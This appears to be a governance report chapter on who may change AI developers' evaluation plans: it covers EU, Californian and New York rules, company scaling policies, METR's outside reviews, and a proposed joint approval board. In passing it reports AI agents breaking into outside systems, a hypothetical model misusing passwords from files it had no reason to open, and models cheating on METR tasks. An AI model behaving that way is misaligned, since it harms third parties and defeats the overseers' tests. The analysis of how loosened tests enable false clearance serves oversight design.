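EU and Californian law both require a developer that changes how it tests its models to report and explain the change, usually afterwards. The developer doesn't need anyone's consent first under either law. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These rules mainly cover a developer's *framework*, the document that describes in general terms how it assesses and controls severe risks. An evaluation plan is more detailed, so a developer can change a cut-off score or a harness without changing its framework.

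### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, sets separate rules for changing a developer's safety framework and for updating the report on a particular model.

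Under Measure 1.3, developers must keep their framework up to date and at least "state-of-the-art". Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Developers must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are not following it. Possible reasons include a serious incident, a near miss or a model with materially new capabilities. In each reassessment, developers must list and explain any departures from the framework since the previous reassessment.

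Under Measure 1.4, a developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, unredacted access to a framework or an update within five business days of confirming it. The developer chooses how to confirm updates and describes the process in the framework. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, so the AI Office should have the text about a week before release. The Code doesn't specify whether the two-week minimum also applies to later updates.

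In the *Model Report*, a developer must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The Code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods and developments that make past test results a poor guide to the real world.

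A better evaluation method therefore doesn't always require an updated report. On CORE-Bench, a new harness raised one model's score from 42% to 78%. A developer that had argued a model was safe because it could solve only 42% of such tasks would have to update its report, but one that had relied on safeguards that work equally well for a more capable model would not.

The Code asks for updates within a "reasonable amount of time", and developers must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and take up to 15 business days to deliver the full one. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

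The rule is stricter when a developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, for example by training it further. The developer must then finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version, but still doesn't need the AI Office's approval.

A developer that follows the Code has to keep its methods current, whereas a US device manufacturer may leave its planned changes unmade.

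### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Code is voluntary, so a fine would have to be for breaching the Act itself.

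On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

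*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

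Constantin also reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests that a developer runs before release. Developers make most changes to an evaluation plan before release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could still read the Model Report, which must describe how the developer ran and scored its tests, but it might have no power over the testing itself.

The enforcement steps reported up to late November were questions, and there was no sign of a fine. The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The AI Office has shown it will reject incomplete answers. It doesn't seem to have publicly challenged a developer's reasons for changing a test, so it is unclear how closely it will examine a changelog.

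### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds and what would cause them to update the framework. They must review it at least once a year and, if they make a "material modification", publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

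The law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Raising a threshold would surely count. A developer could argue that switching to a new harness doesn't count, even if the switch makes false clearance much more likely.

A company faces a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a required document or follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

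New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rule on material modifications and the same 30-day deadline. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
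| In force | Enforcement of the underlying Act began in August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What the developer must explain | Every framework update | Material modifications | Material modifications |
| Who must get the explanation | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Deadline | Five business days after the developer confirms the update | 30 days | 30 days |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

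New York's law also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could presumably use this power to clarify which modifications are material. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws might conflict with the federal government's efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

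### What the companies' own policies allow

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy that allows for later revision. The table describes specific versions, and the companies may have changed the wording since.

| | Who approves a change | What happens if a competitor is less careful | When the public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | An internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The board can reverse decisions | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, under four conditions | It must publicly acknowledge lowering safeguards for this reason, but the policy sets no deadline |
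| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The policy names councils that approve responses to dangerous capabilities, but no procedure for changing the policy | Its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | The policy sets no deadline |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, and would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Before the change takes effect |

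OpenAI's clause is the most precise. The company must first confirm that a rival has released or developed a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it

- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's
- shares information to support that claim.

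These conditions still allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 80%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 85% and remain more protective than the rival, but 15 times as many dangerous requests would get through. It would have to argue that attackers could use the rival's model instead. That may be true, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the argument holds.

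Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer, which makes it hard to tell when the company has used it. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its implied commitment to pause.

Clauses like these leave the test result the same but change its consequences. Everyone can agree that a model is above the threshold while the developer applies weaker safeguards than the policy would normally require. This change is easier to detect than a weaker harness, because nobody has disguised the model's ability.

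Such clauses may also weaken the state laws. A developer that relies on a clause already in its framework can say that it is following the framework and has not modified it, so California's 30-day rule might not apply. The developer would still have to summarise its risk assessments when it released a new model, and one that follows the EU Code would have to justify the remaining risk in its Model Report.

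Of the three companies, only Anthropic promised to publish every change before it took effect. All three kept approval of changes inside the company. Anthropic's trust is the closest to an outside body, but under these versions the board only had to consult it.

### Explaining afterwards or asking first

Trial law requires approval before any substantial modification, unless patients need urgent protection. Anthropic's change to its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, shows how much difference this would make. Neither the Code nor SB 53 applied at the time, but the deadlines would have been as follows:

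| Rule | Date | Position relative to the release on 22 May |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy: publish before the change takes effect | 14 May | Eight days before |
| EU Code: give the AI Office access within five business days | 21 May | One day before |
| California: publish a justification within 30 days | 13 June | 22 days after |
| EU trial law: wait up to 49 days for a decision | 2 July | 41 days after |

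A rule like the one for clinical trials would have required Anthropic to meet the old standard, delay the model or convince a regulator sooner, whereas California's rule would have let it release the model three weeks before explaining the change.

#### The case for explaining afterwards

The most obvious argument against requiring prior approval is speed. Developers release models about every four months, and a slow review would also delay changes that make testing stricter. But a regulator could exempt stricter changes from prior approval, as trial law does with urgent safety measures. Speed is therefore a strong reason to let developers add tests or improve elicitation without prior approval, but a weak reason to let them raise a cut-off without it.

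Another argument is that *the science is immature*. The Code calls finding the best safety methods "an evolving challenge". A regulator that had to approve every test might insist on one that was already saturated, or reject a better harness because it was unfamiliar. But immature science also makes almost any change easier for a developer to justify, because there is no accepted standard to compare it with.

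Finally, *reviewers are scarce*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent" industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out.

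The shortage may matter less than it seems. The experts wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to between five and 15 developers. If each releases three models a year, and each plan needs 2.3 substantial amendments, as in the latest Tufts trial study, the EU would have to review between 35 and 104 amendments a year, or one to three for each member of the unit. Some reviews would take weeks, and the same staff also have to investigate incidents, but the workload may still be manageable. It would be much higher if every change needed approval, so the shortage is mainly a reason to separate substantial changes from minor ones before review.

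#### The case against

An explanation written after a change can be a rationalisation. The Code calls for an explanation of how and why a framework changed, and the state laws call for a justification. None of them requires the developer to disclose who had seen which results when it proposed the change, although trial regulators treat that information as central.

Late notice also limits what a regulator can do. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers. But if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), people will have copies that nobody can recall.

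The most important changes can also fall outside the rules. Suppose a developer raises the cut-off in the 200-task plan from 87 to 90, which more than doubles the chance of false clearance. If the developer wrote in its framework only that it "tests for dangerous hacking ability", the framework stays the same and needs no changelog. The developer would describe how it scored the test in the next Model Report. But the Code's changelog compares versions of the same model's report, so it might not show that the cut-off was lower for the previous model.

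Like a trial sponsor, the developer makes the first decision on whether a change is material. A sponsor that gets this wrong risks having a regulator inspect its records and reject its data. In California, a developer that gets it wrong risks a fine, which could be less than it would earn by releasing its model a day earlier.

On balance, it is reasonable for a developer to explain a change after making it if the change makes the plan stricter, or updates its methods without making a model easier to clear. Explaining afterwards is a poor safeguard when a developer raises a cut-off, drops a test or restricts elicitation shortly before a release, because these changes are the most likely to let a dangerous model be cleared. They are also few enough each year that a shortage of reviewers does not justify skipping prior approval.

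## Designing a joint approval process for developers and testing institutes

If a developer needs consent before it loosens a plan, somebody has to receive the request, work out its effect and answer before the release date. No developer and testing institute seem to have published a joint procedure for this. The nearest precedents are the boards that control changes to aircraft and spacecraft, and outside reviews of AI companies.

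### What developers and institutes have agreed so far

In 2024, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute has similar voluntary arrangements, and the two institutes have tested some models together. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

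The public descriptions cover access and joint research, but they don't seem to explain who picks the tests, who sets the cut-off scores or who has to agree to a change. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government was refusing to release information about its framework. Thirty days also leaves little room for amendments, because at the British trial average of 48 days, approving one substantial change would take longer than the whole period.

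METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss review

The closest recorded case of outsiders changing a test before a release was in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI warned in the model card that attackers could retrain such a model to cause harm, and that the company could not then withdraw it or add safeguards. OpenAI therefore retrained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it would reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

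Reviewers could recommend better elicitation or extra tests, as long as the change was relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could make it within 14 business days (METR, 2025). They read a draft paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model. METR then made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | Others adopted |
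|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Extra tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, while METR's figures add up to eight. The difference may be the last urgent recommendation, which METR considers partly addressed. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the rest.

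One adopted change was to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the three other biology tests, so ProtocolQA might decide whether a model counted as High. The existing version overestimated models' performance. Correcting it would lower their scores, which suited OpenAI, so it was useful that an outsider asked for the checks. All models were then tested on the corrected version, which kept the comparison fair.

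METR had less success when it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasons for them or the registration procedure. Outsiders can't check whether a company kept to a threshold they haven't seen. METR suggests that developers could show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

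OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, because it treats drafts as confidential. METR did so, and reports that its conclusions stayed the same. A joint approval process couldn't work on those terms, because its record has to preserve the differences between versions.

### Outside review at Anthropic

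Anthropic's scaling policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

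Outside reviewers receive the report, redacted only for legal reasons, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's conduct, but its chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Those two approve the report before it goes to the board, so the reviewers will often comment on a decision already made. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board's own review.

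Reviewers have used their freedom to disagree. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later updated that review, kept both versions online and explained the differences in an appendix. METR (2026) did the same for two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The gpt-oss review lacked this kind of version record.

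In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

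In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check METR's judgement on the evidence where that judgement mattered most.

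By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The later assessment drew on much richer evidence, but readers got an incomplete account of it.

Private evidence can change a decision. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said the speedup had plausibly exceeded that factor. An institute that used only the public version to judge a change to this threshold wouldn't know how close the result was to it.

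Gyges (2026) doubts that such arrangements can hold a company back. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last problem is the most serious for joint approval, because if one party can cancel the other's right of consent in the middle of a test, the other can only advise. The agreement should therefore bind both parties at least until the decision on the current model. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies.

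### How aerospace boards approve changes

An aircraft programme has thousands of people working from one agreed design, and a change to one part can invalidate a test of another. Engineers call the agreed version a *baseline*. Any change to it goes through a *configuration control board* in four steps:

1. *Request.* An engineer describes the exact change, the reason for it, and the parts and documents it affects.
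2. *Impact analysis.* Specialists estimate its effect on safety, performance, cost, schedule and earlier tests.
3. *Decision.* Board members give advice, and the chair, usually the programme manager, decides and signs an order.
4. *Version record.* Staff record the change, which units have it and whether the work is complete. Auditors later compare the actual product with the record.

In US military programmes, a contractor needs the government's approval for a major change. It can make minor changes itself, but a government representative checks that they are minor. British trial rules lack this check and only require a sponsor to keep a record of a change it considers minor. Military guidance has also set targets for decisions on major changes: 48 hours for an emergency, 30 days for an urgent change and 90 days for a routine one.

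The chair's role is harder to copy. A military programme manager represents the customer, who can refuse to accept the aircraft. A testing institute is not a customer, and a developer's programme manager would be deciding on a test that the developer's own model must pass before release.

A board's records also have to reach the people who make the final decision. In 1985, after damage to the seals in a space shuttle booster, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. The booster project's manager waived it for six flights in a row before the Challenger accident in January 1986. The commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

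### Building the process

#### Who may request a change

Any member of staff at the developer or the institute should be able to file a request to change the plan, as should outside contractors who wrote or ran a test. Accepting requests only from the parties' official representatives would keep the number down, but the people who run the tests usually notice faults first, and a manager with a release date to meet may prefer not to pass them on. A secretary checks within two working days that the request is complete, without judging its merits.

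#### What a request must contain

- The old and new wording, or both versions of the software
- The reason for the change, and the date when somebody first noticed the problem
- Everyone involved in the request who has seen results from the model under review, and which results they saw
- The effect on reference models
- The effect on the chance of false clearance, and on the chance that a safe model fails
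- Earlier results that need a rerun or new marks
- The planned release date

A large change to an evaluation plan can look like a minor edit. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to the technology news site eWEEK (2026). METR considers the higher figure beyond its test's reliable range. A request to "clarify the treatment of cheating" could change the estimate by that much without the wording showing it.

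It is safer for the institute to run the reference models for the impact analysis and for the developer to comment on the results. The requester could write the analysis, as in many engineering projects, but a developer may have tried several analyses before submitting one. If the institute wrote the disputed test, an outside evaluator should do the analysis.

#### Who decides

| Decision rule | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
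|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Fast, and needs few reviewers | The developer can loosen the plan just before a release |
| Institute veto | The party with no product to release has the last word | The institute can protect a faulty test or simply not answer |
| Consent of both | Neither party can move the cut-off alone | The developer can block a better harness |
| Independent chair | Somebody can end a dispute | Few experts have no ties to either party, and a chair may look for a compromise |

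Notice is enough for a change that can only make clearance harder, but any change that could make it easier should need the consent of both parties. An independent chair, appointed by both for a fixed term, should settle only disputes over whether a stricter change is unreasonable or whether a test written by the institute is faulty. Anthropic's criteria for outside evaluators, which include expertise and no equity in the company, would also suit a chair.

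The original 5% ceiling on the chance of false clearance should bind the chair as well. Suppose the developer wants to raise the cut-off in the 200-task plan from 87 to 95, and the chair settles on 91. That compromise would raise the chance of false clearance from 3.8% to 11%.

#### Deadlines

| Change | Procedure | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't alter clearance | The developer records it, and tells the institute if it affects past results | None | It takes effect |
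| Already on the approved list | The institute checks the validation results | 3 working days | The old version stays |
| Can only make clearance harder | One party notifies the other, which may appeal to the chair | 5 working days | It takes effect |
| Could make clearance easier | Both parties have to agree | 15 working days | The old version stays |
| Urgent response to a hazard | Either party acts at once and sends its evidence within seven days | 15 working days for the amendment | The urgent measure stays |

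The limit of fifteen working days is about a sixth of the four months between models. A shorter limit would encourage approvals without analysis, while a longer one would give the institute more power to delay a release. The institute may pause the review period once, for at most five working days, to ask questions.

#### During a deadlock

If the parties disagree about a change to the plan and both versions are usable, they can run both and use the higher score, as in the bridging procedure. This works better than keeping the old plan until they agree, which would let the developer gain by refusing every better harness, or applying the stricter version, which would let the institute impose an unreasonable test just by proposing it. The chair has five working days to rule on an appeal.

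If a fault makes the old test unusable and the parties can't agree on a repair, the model doesn't get clearance. The developer can still release it with the stricter safeguards in the plan, so neither party can use the dispute to block the release indefinitely.

#### The record and its publication

Each version of the plan gets a number, a date and a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). The developer and the testing institute each keep a copy of the change record, which includes each request, the analysis, the names of the people who decided and any dissent. The record also includes refused and withdrawn requests, because otherwise a developer could submit the same change repeatedly under different names.

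Publishing the record immediately would let critics object before the release, but it could also reveal product plans or weaknesses in safeguards. Publishing it a year later would protect those secrets, but too late to be useful for the current decision. A reasonable compromise is to publish the fingerprint and a one-line description when the parties make the decision, then the full record, except the test tasks, on the day of release. A good model for the summary is the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the company's thresholds, redactions and review rules since the previous report.

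Cotra (2026) gives a further reason to publish the evidence as well as the decision. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that plans to audit AI companies are getting ahead of the science, because no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Other researchers can't help develop those methods if they see only an institute's verdict. The chair, not the developer, should therefore decide disputed redactions, and the institute should always be free to disclose that a redaction affected its conclusion.

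### Three requests

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Tuesday 1 June 2027 and to run the 200-task test from 19 to 21 May.

#### A better harness three weeks before release

On 11 May, the institute learns that the developer's new coding product includes a stronger harness than the one in the plan. Overnight, it runs three reference models in both harnesses, and they score three to six percentage points higher in the new one. There isn't time for a full bridging study, so the institute asks to add the new harness and keep the old one. The extra run can only make clearance harder, so the five-day procedure applies.

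The developer appeals on 13 May because the harness is new to its safety staff. The chair rejects the appeal on 18 May, ruling that a harness good enough for customers is suitable for the test. The model solves 80 tasks in the old harness and 93 in the new one. Because 93 is above the cut-off of 87, the model isn't cleared, and the developer releases it on 1 June with stricter safeguards. Under a notice-only rule, the developer could have ignored the request and cleared the model with the score of 80.

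If the developer itself had asked on 11 May to *replace* the old harness, both parties would have had to agree. Because of a public holiday on 31 May, their deadline would have been 2 June, a day after the planned release. The old harness would have stayed in the test unless they had agreed sooner.

#### A saturated test

The same plan includes 100 questions on laboratory faults, and a model can be cleared only if it answers 55 or fewer correctly. On 12 January, another company's model passes the score that triggers building a successor test. The institute files a request with a design for the new test, and the parties approve the request on 2 February.

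The successor test isn't ready in May, when the new model answers 91 of the old questions correctly. On 12 May, the developer asks to drop the test and rely on a survey of its biologists. The institute refuses on 17 May because the survey was not in the plan and the developer proposed it after seeing the score. The developer releases the model with the stricter biology safeguards.

The developer's complaint has some merit, because the old test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. METR faced a version of this problem in June 2026, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of a little extra information from Anthropic. That was a sensible way to form an opinion, but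 an agreed plan would have had to allow for such evidence in advance.

The successor test is ready on 1 September, between one model and the next. No new model could pass the old test, so the parties agree to waive the usual overlap for new models and instead run three older reference models on both tests.

#### A hazard found in training

On 4 March, the developer's staff notice that the unfinished model sometimes uses passwords from files it had no reason to open. They cut the model off from systems with real passwords the same day and send their evidence to the institute on 8 March, three days before the deadline.

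The institute sets the threshold at misusing passwords in 1% of real situations. It expects the developer to retrain the model after a failure, so it splits the 5% chance of false clearance equally between two attempts. At 2.5% per attempt, the model must complete 368 runs without misusing a password to pass. The parties approve the amendment on 25 March, the last day allowed.

The model misuses passwords in three runs on 19 April. The developer retrains it, and on 17 May the new version completes 368 fresh runs without a violation. If both versions had been at the threshold and neither had recognised the test, the chance of at least one passing would still have been below 5%. The drawback is that a much safer model, which misuses passwords in only 0.1% of situations, would fail a given attempt 31% of the time.

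If the developer's staff had said nothing until May, the process would have had no record of a delay, and an auditor would need the training logs to find one.

### How the process can fail

Either party can use delay to gain leverage. An institute might hold back an answer to get access to other data, and a developer might file a request so late that refusal seems unreasonable. Signs of this in the record would include questions that arrive on the last day and similar requests that take very different times to decide. If 20 requests arose at random times over the four months between models, three or four would be expected in the last three weeks, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in 1,000. Late requests can also be honest, because faults tend to appear when testing starts, so an auditor should compare the filing date with the date somebody first noticed the problem.

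*Rubber-stamping* is harder to prove. If a careful board would refuse a tenth of requests, it has a 1.5% chance of approving 40 in a row. But a run like that could also mean that a good secretary persuaded people to withdraw the bad requests. The auditor can learn more by asking new reviewers to decide some of the requests again without knowing the original outcomes. If four of the 40 approvals were wrong, a random sample of ten would have a 70% chance of including at least one. The auditor could also request approval for a harness with a deliberate weakness, and withdraw the request before anyone uses the harness.

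A board with too few staff may approve changes that it has not tested. Time pressure has already limited outside evaluations. For example, METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and tried only simple harnesses (Briefly, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores.

Average workload is a poor guide to how many reviewers an institute needs. The low end of the earlier estimate for the EU is about 35 amendments a year for 15 models from five developers. If each amendment takes ten working days of staff time, two full-time reviewers could handle the yearly total. But if three of the developers each test a model in the same three weeks, the institute needs almost five reviewers for that period. An auditor should look for approvals that cluster just before the deadline and for analyses with no new runs of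 the reference models.

Finally, *reviewers may defend their own tests*. Somebody who spent a year writing 200 tasks will find it hard to accept that 12 of them are broken. The institute should ask a test's author to explain how the tasks should work, but keep the author out of decisions about the test. If the institute rejects fault reports about its own tests much more often than reports about other people's, the auditor should have outside experts attempt a sample of the disputed tasks.

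Anthropic's policy already provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A similar audit of a joint board would catch a missed deadline, but it would miss a test harness that both parties approved on time and that made every later model look weaker. The auditor can find this problem only by rerunning a reference model under the original version of the plan and comparing the scores.
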